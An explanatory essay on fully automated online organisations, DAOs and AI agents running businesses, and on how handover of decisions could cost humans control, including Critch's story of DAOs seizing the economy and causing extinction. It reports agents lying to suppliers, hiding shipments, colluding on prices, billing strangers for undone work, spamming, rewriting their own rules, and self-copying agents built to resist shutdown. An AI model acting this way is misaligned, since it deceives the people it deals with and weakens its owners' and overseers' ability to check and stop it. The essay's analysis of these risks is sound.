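# Fully automated online organisations and the gradual loss of human control

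## What a fully automated online organisation is, and the scenario at issue

A fully automated online organisation is an enterprise that works mainly over the internet and in which software makes the decisions, from daily operations to strategy, without human approval. It might earn money by trading, lending or publishing, and it might pay people to do what software cannot. Cryptocurrency enthusiasts were sketching companies without managers by 2013, before there was software that could make the idea work. Researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) later used a similar idea to show how people could lose control of an economy without any single machine seizing it.

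The subject has become practical because some small-business owners now give AI systems work that used to occupy whole teams, and a few let those systems spend money and hire staff. Handover is the step-by-step transfer of decisions from people to software inside an organisation, and it can end somewhere nobody intended. The fear is that it ends in a loss of human control, a condition in which people can no longer correct or stop automated systems without suffering losses they could not bear. The definition mentions these losses because people can nearly always stop a machine somehow, if only by cutting the power to everything around it.

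### Agents, blockchains, smart contracts and DAOs

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser, code or a payment account. A chatbot asked to chase a shop's unpaid invoices drafts a letter, whereas an agent looks up who owes what, writes to each customer, checks the bank account a week later and writes again to those who have not paid.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that even companies that sell agents stress different things. OpenAI emphasises the independent completion of tasks, while Anthropic emphasises the model's control over its own process and tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, offers a more usable test. An autonomous agent has a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude)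 as its controller, keeps its state between sessions, plans in several steps, uses outside tools, and acts without a person approving each step. *ASTELD* also borrows a five-level scale of autonomy, which runs from a tool that needs an instruction for every action to operation with no human oversight. It places the agent program OpenClaw as high as the fourth level, where the agent breaks a complex goal into parts and carries it out by itself.

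A blockchain is a shared record of transactions. Many computers keep the record at once and follow a common procedure for agreeing on what it contains, so normally no single party can alter or halt it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Bitcoin has gone well over a decade without a major outage, though other chains have had repeated ones. To hold money on a blockchain, a person or a program needs only a wallet, which is essentially a secret key that authorises payments, and no bank has to check who has the key. But much of this money is in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, and the company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze it.

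A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by its own rules. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, which was designed to run such programs, gives an example in *DAOs, DACs, DAs and More* (2014). A client who wants to pay someone $500 to build a website pays the money into the contract, which locks it. When the builder reports that the site is ready and the client agrees, the contract releases the money to the builder. If the builder gives up, they can send a message that returns the money to the client. If the two disagree, a judge named in the contract decides after seven days. The program cannot inspect the website itself and relies on input from people or data feeds, which limits how much of a business anyone can build from smart contracts alone.

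A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a body that keeps its funds and rules in smart contracts. In practice, people usually steer it using the votes that come with holding its tokens.

### Automation at the centre, humans at the edges

The name suggests more autonomy than most DAOs have because its inventors had in mind a company that runs itself. The glossary entry *Decentralized Autonomous Organization* traces the term to "decentralized autonomous corporation", which cryptocurrency enthusiasts used in forums and chats before it spread more widely in 2013. Buterin helped spread it. In a magazine article of the time, which Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Companies Start To Run Themselves?* quotes, he asked whether one could write a company's mission statement as code, creating a contract that would bring in revenue, pay people for particular jobs and find its own hardware, with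 nobody directing it from above.

Gizmodo also repeats an example by the writer David Morris, in which a city has a bike-rental scheme with no company behind it. The program that manages the scheme runs on hundreds or thousands of local computers, whose owners earn the scheme's own currency in return. It looks after bikes and payments, spends its revenue on repairs, finds mechanics online and rates their work. A more advanced version would study traffic data, choose sites for new stations and arrange for someone to build them. This early, fairly optimistic account also included a warning that police and governments would find a badly designed or malicious scheme very hard to shut down.

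By 2014 Buterin had described the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) as "automation at the center, humans at the edges". A DAO exists on the internet, owns some property, and hires individuals for tasks that the program cannot do. An ordinary company has people at its centre, whatever machines it uses. What Buterin called a decentralised organisation also has people at its centre, but they make decisions by voting under rules that a blockchain enforces. At the far end of his scheme is a full artificial intelligence, which would not need people at the centre or the edges.

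He admitted that it is hard to separate decisions made by people from decisions made by software, since anyone who controls all the information that reaches a program in effect controls what it does. He therefore distinguished the two kinds of organisation by what counts as a malfunction. If a majority of members band together to push the organisation in a direction of their choosing, that is a bug in a DAO but normal operation in a decentralised organisation. Bitcoin mostly qualified as a DAO on this test, with one exception. In 2013 two versions of its software disagreed about whether a block of transactions was valid, and the record split into two branches. The operators of the mining pools, which contribute much of the computing power behind Bitcoin, met in an online chat and agreed to back one branch, which overtook the other after six hours. Although nobody was in charge of Bitcoin,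 these operators were able to coordinate quickly enough to steer it in an emergency.

DAOs then developed around the voting part of Buterin's scheme. Allen and colleagues describe bodies in which votes are weighted by the number of tokens a member holds, so wealth brings power, and many members do not vote. Buterin now thinks token voting is inefficient and open to capture, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin calls for 'different and better' DAOs beyond token-holder voting* (2026). The original design had no centre capable of judgement. An organisation run by fixed rules could pay a mechanic, for example, but could not assess her explanation of why a repair cost twice the estimate.

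AI agents can at least attempt that, and they have revived the older idea. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) describes organisations that people may found but that AI runs largely or entirely, planning and adapting after launch without further instruction. Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, treats blockchains as useful to such an organisation but not essential. That seems right, because a set of agents with a normal bank account and a rented server could also fit the description. In June 2025 he judged that organisations capable of sophisticated operations of this kind did not yet exist.

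Buterin has criticised the combination. When a developer announced a self-funding AI agent in February 2026, he replied that lengthening the "feedback distance" between humans and AIs was not good for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. His complaint about the present was only that agents at such a distance produce junk instead of solving anyone's problems.

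### Who decides, and who can stop it

Allen and colleagues separate two questions that people often confuse when they call such systems autonomous: who makes the decisions, and who can stop the system. AI researchers call a system autonomous when it acts on its own perception and experience rather than only following a script. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. A plainer name is decision autonomy, the ability of a system to choose its own actions without an instruction for each. Blockchain developers call a program autonomous when it withstands tampering, censorship and shutdown. This is execution autonomy, the ability of a system to keep running when its operator or anyone else wants to stop it.

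A system can have either kind of autonomy without the other. A current AI agent has a good deal of decision autonomy, but the administrator of its server can still switch it off. A smart contract that pays out a fixed sum every Friday may run for decades without making any decisions. Allen and colleagues use this distinction to dispute a common industry claim that an agent becomes autonomous once it has a crypto wallet. The wallet does not make the agent more intelligent or harder to shut down. It lets the agent pay for things without a person approving each payment, but conventional payment systems can be set up to allow that too.

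An online organisation is fully automated when software makes all its decisions, even if the owner could close the whole business with one command. How much control people keep depends on execution autonomy. Real cases combine decision autonomy and execution autonomy in different ways.

Some founders work alone and leave the rest to agents. *Small Business Owners Are Replacing Entire Teams With AI* (Hill, 2026) describes founders who manage teams of agents covering all of their operations. Paperclip, an open-source program, arranges agents as a company, with an organisation chart, goals, budgets and points where work waits for approval. In *Paperclip AI Review 2026*, Ganglani (2026) spent a weekend trying to build a "zero-human" company with it and concluded that the company still needed a human. A firm like this is not fully automated, however few people it employs, because the owner makes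 the decisions and can stop it. It is harder to classify a firm whose founder clicks "approve" on everything unread, because the software is making the decisions even though a human formally approves each one. It seems sensible to count an approval only where the person might realistically have refused. By that standard, a firm can become fully automated without anyone changing its settings.

A DAO that token holders steer by vote does not meet the definition, because people make its decisions and the software carries them out. It can still be harder to stop than the one-person firm, because no owner can switch off the contracts at its core. People usually keep some control, however. Allen and colleagues report that trusted signers often manage a DAO's treasury through a wallet that needs several signatures, and that many DAOs have a security council that can overturn votes. The classification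 could change if software took part in the voting itself. Benedict mentions DAOs that have experimented with AI to screen proposals and allocate voting power.

Skyfall AI, a startup in San Francisco, comes closer. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that a network of Skyfall's agents now runs three small digital businesses, which the company bought for this purpose. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One business has raised its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's is still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to assess. In Fortune (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs similarly claims that agents now run real businesses and hire staff.

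During a routine website update at Skyfall, a growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth. Neither took responsibility, and one lacked the access it needed. The system eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now steps in when agents disagree. The software was therefore deciding, within limits, how the firm is organised, which is more than most people mean by daily operations. Skyfall's businesses still fall short of full automation because a person decides on strategy and can end the experiment. How far short they fall depends on which decisions count as the most important. The owner decides which ones do, and hands over more control each time they remove a decision from that list.

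An agent may have its own wallet and no active owner. Automaton, an open-source template that Bankless described in February 2026, shows how such an agent could operate. The agent must earn enough to pay for its own computing. It monitors its wallet balance along with its tasks, cuts its spending when the balance runs low, and stops when it reaches zero. Someone has to launch the agent, but that person need not stay involved. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) considers what happens when the owner dies, loses the keys, or is a DAO whose members have stopped participating. The blockchain doesn't record any of these events, and the wallet keeps paying. The paper calls the result a feral agent, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild. It is a piece of speculative design and includes an imaginary technical standard from 2035 that requires every agent to have a human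 owner and an heir. However, it draws on one working example, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, where agents hold their own wallets, issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successor agents.

An ownerless agent of this sort that carries on a business meets the definition, because software makes all of its decisions, but people may still be able to stop it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets out four levels of independence. At the lowest, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing, and can withdraw them. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or account, so whoever shuts that down can disable the agent, however much money it has. At the third, the agent copies itself to new machines faster than others can take the copies down, and at the fourth it also rewrites its own strategies and code as conditions change.

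In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods in realistic conditions. One problem is that an agent can complete a task and still spend more on computing and tools than the task brings in. Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive test that measured revenue and running costs together. Long stretches of work are also difficult because an agent builds on its own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows.

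An organisation with anonymous owners falls between one with a known owner and one with none. Benedict opens with an organisation that starts trading shares one morning, holds significant stakes in a dozen firms by noon, and uses inside knowledge to trade ahead of others. Its human owners are anonymous, and the authorities cannot find anyone to hold responsible. The owners could presumably stop it, but a regulator who cannot find them is in much the same position as if they did not exist. We therefore have to ask separately whether the owner, the companies that host an organisation and the state can stop it.

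### Critch's story of the DAO economy

Most of this concerns individual organisations. The best-known account of what many of them might do together is "The Production Web, v.1d: DAOs", a story by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch. It is one of several versions in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, and the one in which events move fastest. Its DAOs are the kind Buterin describes, with automation at the centre.

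On day 1 a fictional company, CoinMart, invents a digital currency called GasCoin. On the same day it releases free software that can bargain in ordinary language, to encourage heavy use of GasCoin and so raise its value. Developers use the software to build DAOs. Each DAO searches the web for potentially profitable business relationships, brokers them by email, and takes a cut in GasCoin through smart contracts. Five DAOs are running by day 30 and dozens by day 60. Loosely speaking, each aims to maximise production and exchange in its industry, but its behaviour actually comes from a large, opaque set of parameters that training has tuned to yield productive business practices.

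DAOs that bargain better earn more GasCoin, so within their first week most are making deals with human companies for computing power to experiment with new methods. By day 90, many can predict and deal with human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably, and some can infer private information from public traces. Many also run their own AI research programmes. One DAO sets up anonymous news sites. Between days 90 and 100, these sites begin to leak true information about existing companies, which shifts the companies' positions just enough to make them more willing to do business with DAOs. Other DAOs copy the sites between days 120 and 180. By day 150, DAOs have productive arrangements with almost every major company. Customers are pleased because goods and services have become plentiful and many are free.

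Few people besides well-connected executives and government agencies with surveillance powers notice how much of the economy now passes through DAOs. Before anyone organises a response, several DAOs have contracted with mining and construction companies to extract raw materials and build large, well-defended facilities. Others have commissioned machines of their own design from manufacturers. All this construction starts within the first six months.

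Between months 6 and 12 of the scenario, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys controlling shares in many large property companies and starts to build free solar-powered homes, with robotic farms to feed the residents. It hires roughly 100,000 carpenters worldwide, nearly a tenth of the trade. With robots to help, a team of ten can finish a house in six hours, and the project completes 10,000 houses a day, about as many as all the world's cities were building before. Robots gradually replace the carpenters, who leave with generous severance pay, and the rate rises to 100,000 houses a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, and the DAOs give many homeowners cars, yachts or new houses so that they will not press for regulation. Some officials are uneasy, but governments are slower to act together than they would be in a pandemic because the DAOs appear to be doing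 good.

In the second year a DAO brokers the abolition of nuclear weapons, and sends armed drones to some of the leaders who have to agree. Three DAOs then begin to cover the Earth with factories that build more factories. By the time people see that the DAO economy does not serve their long-term survival, the factories are too well defended and too essential to everyone's basic needs for anyone to stop them. Farmland, drinking water and other resources that humans need but machines do not run out, and humans go extinct.

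Critch offers this as an illustration, not a forecast, and takes no position on how fast it could happen, so the dates deserve little weight. He tells several versions to show that the outcome depends little on which company or program takes which step, as long as competition keeps pushing in the same direction. It depends much more on what the DAOs can do by day 90. If software cannot understand and manage human institutions extremely reliably, the leaks will not have their intended effect and the deals will not follow.

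For most of the first year in the story, it is still technically possible to stop the DAOs. Mines, building sites and data centres all stand in some country's territory, and 100,000 carpenters could stop working. People leave the DAOs alone because they like what they are getting. Later, the DAOs gain physical defences and people come to depend on them for food and shelter. By then, stopping them would cause more hardship than people could bear.

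### The argument in six premises

Without the yachts and the drones, the case for taking such organisations seriously comes down to six premises.

1. Owners hand over decisions. They pass one kind of decision after another to software, partly under pressure from competitors, until some firms run with no human in charge.

2. Online businesses can pay for themselves. Trading, lending and online content can earn an automated organisation enough to cover its computing and other costs, with no human sponsor.

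3. They can act through people. An organisation with no body can pay human proxies: people or human-run firms that carry out, sign or front something for it, knowingly or not.

4. Law lets them exist without human owners. The usual candidate is the zero-member company, a limited liability company that continues to exist after its last human or corporate member has left.

5. They are hard to oversee. Outsiders cannot readily find out who or what is making the decisions, or on what grounds.

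6. They are hard to stop, either because they have execution autonomy or because too many people have come to rely on them.

The conclusion is that many such organisations together would put events beyond human control.

The argument depends more on the premise about income than on the one about law. An organisation that cannot cover its own costs needs a sponsor, who can stop paying. If the premise about law were false, the argument would lose little, since a company whose registered owner never looks at it operates much like a company without an owner.

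Even if all six are true, the conclusion also requires that people depend on the organisations. In 2014 Buterin gave the computer virus as an existing example of a program that survives with no deliberate human action. Viruses have been hard to stop for decades, but people have remained in control because hardly anyone depends on a virus for anything. By contrast, the DAOs in Critch's story supply houses and food.

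## Why owners hand over decisions one after another

An owner hands over one kind of decision because software makes it faster or more cheaply. Rivals do the same, and then another kind of decision becomes the one that slows the business down. The first premise therefore does not require owners to accept a firm with no human in charge outright, which few would do.

### How human review becomes the slowest step

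An online shop might employ people to answer complaints and decide on refunds. The owner buys software that reads each complaint and proposes a refund, and keeps one employee to approve the proposals. Customers who used to wait two days now wait an hour, nearly all of it for the employee's approval. Once competing shops buy similar software, the first shop loses its advantage, but it can't go back to the old way without becoming the slowest in the market. If the owner wants to get ahead again, the obvious next step is to remove the employee's approval.

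Human review becomes harder to sustain as the number of decisions grows. Suppose the software makes 2,000 decisions a day and a reviewer takes three minutes over each. In eight hours the reviewer can check 160, or 8%. The owner can hire about twelve more reviewers, slow the business down, or let whole classes of decision through without review, such as all refunds below a certain amount. The owner could also tell the one reviewer to approve all 2,000, but the reviewer would have about 14 seconds for each and could properly check hardly any of them.

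Review is worth paying for only if it costs less than the mistakes it catches would. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, a three-minute check costs $1.50. When the software gets one decision in a hundred wrong and the reviewer catches every mistake, checking saves money only if the average mistake would cost the firm more than $150. Once better software gets only one in a thousand wrong, that threshold rises to $1,500. The case for checking therefore weakens each time the software improves, and an owner who does this calculation for each type of decision will hand over small refunds well before large contracts.

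The same calculation suggests that owners will be slower to hand over decisions near the top of a firm. A decision to borrow $200,000 might come up once a year, and an hour of the owner's time costs very little compared with the loan, so automating the approval saves little. Owners would need a reason besides the cost of their time to hand over strategy as well. Rivals might act so fast that taking a week to think loses the deal, or the owner might rely so heavily on the software's forecasts that the approval adds nothing. Both seem plausible to me, but they are extra assumptions that the refund example does not support.

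An owner can also have a random sample of decisions checked after the software has made them. A fault that affects one decision in a hundred produces about 20 bad decisions a day, and a reviewer who checks 160 decisions at random will see one or two of them. A fault that produces one bad decision a day will go unseen for about twelve days on average. Sampling is decent quality control, and it leaves a person able to correct the software. But the reviewer finds mistakes only after the software has acted, which is a much bigger problem for a payment that nobody can reverse than for a $20 refund.

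Some owners may look for decisions to hand over. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a conference of chief operating officers to build a "shadow copy" of their company, let an AI run it alongside the real one, and see where it fails. Andon Labs tests AI systems by having them run businesses. An owner who followed Petersson's advice would learn which decisions still need people and which apparently don't.

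### Critch's robust agent-agnostic process

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch calls patterns like this robust agent-agnostic processes, meaning that they tend to play out whichever agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and that person catches up, which makes the process robust. It is also agent-agnostic, because the group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

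He illustrates the idea with slower versions of the DAO story. In version 1a, management is automated first. Competing technology companies sell software that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff with almost no help from them, and can even settle some disputes between colleagues. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms begin to trade materials, property, construction and utilities mainly with one another. One of them then develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the workers at most of these firms.

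Version 1b starts with engineering. The first product writes code from ordinary-language instructions, and engineers use it to automate most of their own jobs, in some firms including the chief technology officer's. Some companies use it to build software that negotiates deals. Later, one of the automated firms develops management software that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as before, and in both versions people lose control and eventually die out.

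The two versions end the same way because a firm that has automated only half of its work still has to wait for people to do the other half. When software takes over either management or engineering, the people doing the other job become the slowest part of the firm, and customers and investors reward whoever removes that delay. Critch describes this competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that keeps people in the slow steps loses business to firms that don't, so automated firms do a growing share of the work even if many owners refuse to automate. In a further version, 1c, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies and their banks. Some countries relax their rules to attract these companies and see their economies boom, and stricter countries either relax their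 own rules or lose importance.

If Critch is right, persuading a single firm to keep its reviewers achieves little, because its customers can go elsewhere. A rule requiring every shop to review refunds above $100 would slow them all equally, so none would lose customers to another by obeying it. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a "tolerable level", but admits that someone still has to work out what that level is for each industry.

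### What could break the process

Critch's stories assume that firms generally make the most efficient change available and that those that don't soon suffer for it. A reader commenting on the piece objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may rebel, but expects that more detailed scenarios could deal with most of these objections. Such inefficiency probably affects how quickly companies hand over decisions more than whether they do. A dominant company can afford to keep its reviewers for ten years, but it gains nothing by keeping them unless they are worth their pay.

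Liability could make human checks worth their cost. If a firm has to compensate the people its software harms, the owner must add possible damages to the average cost of a mistake. A small chance of a $500,000 claim could justify having a person check every decision of that type, and rivals face the same threat. Liability works only where somebody notices the harm, can prove it and can find the firm. In version 1a, the automated companies supply so much so cheaply that nobody can convincingly argue in court that they have done harm.

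Some customers will also pay extra to deal with a person. That seems likely to protect human work that customers see, such as giving advice and handling complaints, much more than pricing, purchasing or advertising. A shop could employ people to serve customers while software decides everything else.

Finally, mistakes may cost firms more than they save by removing their reviewers, in which case they will lose to firms that keep them. Competition then discourages owners from handing over decisions. Whether competition encourages or discourages handover depends on how well AI runs a business, and the results vary a good deal with how much of the business people had already built.

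### Skyfall's three firms

The clearest commercial case is Steve-001, the network of agents behind Skyfall's three small businesses. Skyfall AI's launch announcement of November 2026 explains how the owner and the agents divide decisions. Before an action runs, a policy engine checks it against an ordered list of rules about the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers. The engine then runs the action automatically, runs it and notifies the owner, holds it for approval or blocks it. An owner could, for instance, let the agents issue refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally.

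People chose which firms to buy, set the goals and the limits, and kept the business-critical decisions. Within those limits, the agents decided quite a lot. They tried different approaches to customer emails, compared the results, and rewrote their own instructions to match what worked best. They also rewrote their rules to stop two agents from repeatedly handing each other the same task.

PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reported in July that Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations, while people signed the acquisition papers, set up the banking and filed the taxes. By November the owner also had the last word on the biggest decisions. So far, even a company that sells automation has not handed over strategy, roughly as the arithmetic of review would lead us to expect. Skyfall still aims for full automation, and has set aside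 $2 million to buy five more startups and run them "completely autonomously".

Raising the $30 limit to $100 would take one edit, and refunds between those amounts would no longer need a person. The announcement also says that the policy engine uses some rules "learnt over time" along with those the owner sets, and that the agents' changes to themselves must stay within the owner's limits. It does not explain how the learnt rules relate to those limits. If a learnt rule can only add restrictions, the owner loses no control, but if it can grant permission where the owner has set no rule, the software is setting some of its own permissions.

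Stanciuc reported that revenue was up 127.7% at one firm and 3% below the purchase level at another. These figures are encouraging for Skyfall but weak as evidence. Agents had run the two firms for little more than two months, and there was no similar firm under human management to compare them with. A buyer who put fresh money and attention into a neglected product might also have raised its sales. The announcement does not give profits or the cost of running the agents. Revenue at the second firm had fallen steadily for five years, though, so keeping it nearly level may be a better result than the 3% drop suggests.

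Earlier companies with an "AI CEO" had handed over less. The Chinese games company NetDragon and the drinks company Dictador both announced one, but human executives still made the major decisions, according to PYMNTS. PYMNTS also notes that investors could buy small firms and use AI to manage them, since management costs are part of what makes small acquisitions expensive. Handover could then spread even if most existing owners did not want it, because some would sell to people who did.

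### Running a theme park in a simulator

Skyfall's researchers tried AI on a game before the company bought any firms. *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated theme park whose manager takes one action each morning, such as building a ride, hiring a mechanic or choosing what to research. Simulated guests, who behave partly at random, then spend the day in the park. The easy version lasts 50 days. The medium version lasts 100, and the manager must do research to unlock better rides and staff, so planning ahead matters more. People wrote the rules, the manual and the goal of maximising the park's final value, and the AI made every decision in the game.

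GPT-5 scored highest among the language models, with 8.8% of the human benchmark on the easy version and 4.4% on the medium one. Several models paid for research into an expensive roller coaster but never built it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro waited on over 40% of their turns in the medium version. A hundred days of practice raised GPT-5's score on medium to 6.5% but hardly changed its score on easy.

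The comparison favoured the human players, whose scores came from an online leaderboard where they could retry the same parks without limit and share strategies. The models all date from 2025, and better ones have since replaced them, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

In a side experiment, the researchers gave GPT-5 Nano, a small and weak model, a perfect simulator of the park so that it could test plans four days ahead. Its score on medium difficulty rose from 0.44% to 1.60%. When another language model predicted the results instead, its score on easy difficulty fell from 0.29% to 0.06%. Steve-001 also plans with a simulation, which it builds from each firm's records. That simulation can't be perfect, and Steve-001's decisions will presumably be only as good as its forecasts.

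### The vending machines

Andon Labs began with a simpler business, a vending machine that it installed in Anthropic's San Francisco office around the middle of 2025 and left an AI agent to run without human input. Petersson told Lichtenberg that after six months it was doing so well that it had become slightly boring, and by June 2026 he doubted that people could do much better. However, people had supplied the machine and put it in an office full of potential customers. Petersson was also describing his own company's work, and he gave no figures.

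A similar machine at the Wall Street Journal did much worse. It went bankrupt after reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an item on Andon Market, an AI-managed shop that was itself losing money. A single rule against selling below cost would have prevented the giveaway. A simple rule can usually prevent a fault that somebody has already seen, so human reviewers are most useful for catching faults that nobody has thought to write a rule against.

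About 25 Fortune editors and reporters later tested another Andon agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. It refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and a forged letter on hotel notepaper did not change that. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent handles a single task well but not a hundred at once. A firm that makes 2,000 decisions a day would have to solve that problem before removing its reviewers.

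Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, *Vending-Bench 2*, which allows fairer comparisons between models. An agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to end with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent is told that it will get no help. People choose the machine, its location and the goal, and the agent makes all the business decisions after that.

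The best balance in September 2026 was $15,515, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These balances exclude the fees for running the models, which were $810 a run for Astra and $104 for Sol. After subtracting those fees and the initial $500, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800, so the owner of a real vending machine would hardly care which of the two ran it.

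The record has risen by about $822 a month on a straight-line fit, but newer models do not always do better. Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182, and Claude Fable 5.1 made only $5,422. The scores are also hard to compare with human performance because, as Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out, the original Vending-Bench tested just one person.

Some of the money came from lying. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a discount it had requested and not received. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, and it refused most customers' refund requests.

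A successful lie to a supplier saves the firm money, so an owner who looked only at the bank balance would see a talented buyer. The earlier calculation about review left out such lies because it counted only mistakes that cost the firm money. Competition may therefore encourage owners to stop reading the buyer's emails, unless the supplier discovers the lie or the law holds the owner responsible for it.

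Price-fixing is a similar case. When several models ran competing vending machines, Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it, so developers can apparently change this behaviour from one model to the next. An owner can choose a model that rejects collusion, but someone still has to check which models do.

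### Starting a business with real money

Agents do far worse when they have to find their own customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses. Faisal (2026) describes the setup in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting and email. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. The agents chose the product, built the website, bought the advertising and dealt with customers without human help.

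The 15 businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. They made 12 sales in total, and every business lost money. Claude made 11 of the sales, with businesses including Santa Picked Up and Same Day Funeral Programs, and lost an average of $203 per business. Gemini made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra came first with an average loss of $89. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Astra had concluded that doing nothing would be most profitable, and that this conclusion was based more on pessimism than on data.

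Three days is a very short trial, and most human founders would probably have lost money too. The ranking is more useful as a warning against rewarding agents for short-term profit. An owner who did that over these 77 hours would keep the agent that barely tried and drop the one that found customers.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) shows what can happen with fewer rules. The company gave seven models $300 and a computer each, told them to make as much money as possible, and left them for 72 hours. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them spam. Almost every agent put itself to sleep for most of the time. The seven lost nearly $3,200 in total, about $2,800 of it in fees for running the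 models. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately, so people still made the final decision on whether the money moved.

Starting with an existing product did not change the result. In an earlier trial, reported in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours with instructions to grow it as much as possible. The agent made several sound changes to the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach new users. The app went from 61 to 66 users and brought in no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447.

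### The Remote Labor Index

Agents have improved much faster at work that somebody else has found for them. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

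The agent decides how to do each project, but people have already decided what the client needs, and people judge the result. The index therefore measures whether an owner could hand over production, not whether an agent can find a client, agree a price or decide which jobs to refuse. At a score of 41.3%, nearly six projects in ten still fall short of the professional's standard, and a client who didn't check would pay for all of them. Review is easily worth its cost at that error rate. It might not be if the score reached 99%, and the score rose by almost 39 percentage points in about a year.

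### Small, subsidised and supervised

A fair objection is that every firm in these trials is tiny, somebody else pays its bills, and people stand by to step in. Size matters least for the first premise, since an economy contains many small firms, and owners could hand those over without large companies following. It matters more for Critch's story, in which automated organisations build mines and houses. Petersson told Lichtenberg that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. His rough guess was that AI could run a vending business now, something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He did not explain how he reached those dates, and the losses at Andon Market suggest that even a small shop is much harder to run than a vending machine.

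The subsidies seriously weaken the claim that an agent can support itself. They do less to weaken the claim that owners will hand over decisions, because a profitable firm can pay for software that saves it money. The shop with the refund software only needs an agent that handles refunds more cheaply than an employee does, not one that can build a business from nothing.

The sceptic has the stronger case on supervision. Steve-001, whose owner sets limits and approves the big decisions, has the best commercial results, while the agents that started their own businesses without help all lost money. These trials don't prove that supervision made the difference, because they differ in many other ways. Most importantly, Skyfall's firms already had customers. But if supervision did make the difference, a firm that kept a person in charge of strategy would currently beat one that didn't, and competition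 would push owners towards a partial handover but no further.

The upward trends do not show whether it would stay there. Vending-Bench and the Remote Labor Index show that agents are getting better at running a simple simulated business and at completing commissioned work. Neither measures profit from real customers, and Make Me a Million-Bench is too new to have a trend. More importantly, all three measure what software can do, whereas the first premise is about what owners will let it do. Skyfall plans to publish a dashboard for each of its firms showing the decisions, the agents' work and the changes the system makes to itself. If outsiders can also see which decisions waited for the owner, they can check whether the share of such decisions falls as the agents improve and whether the $30 limit changes.

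## Trading, lending and content as businesses that could pay for themselves

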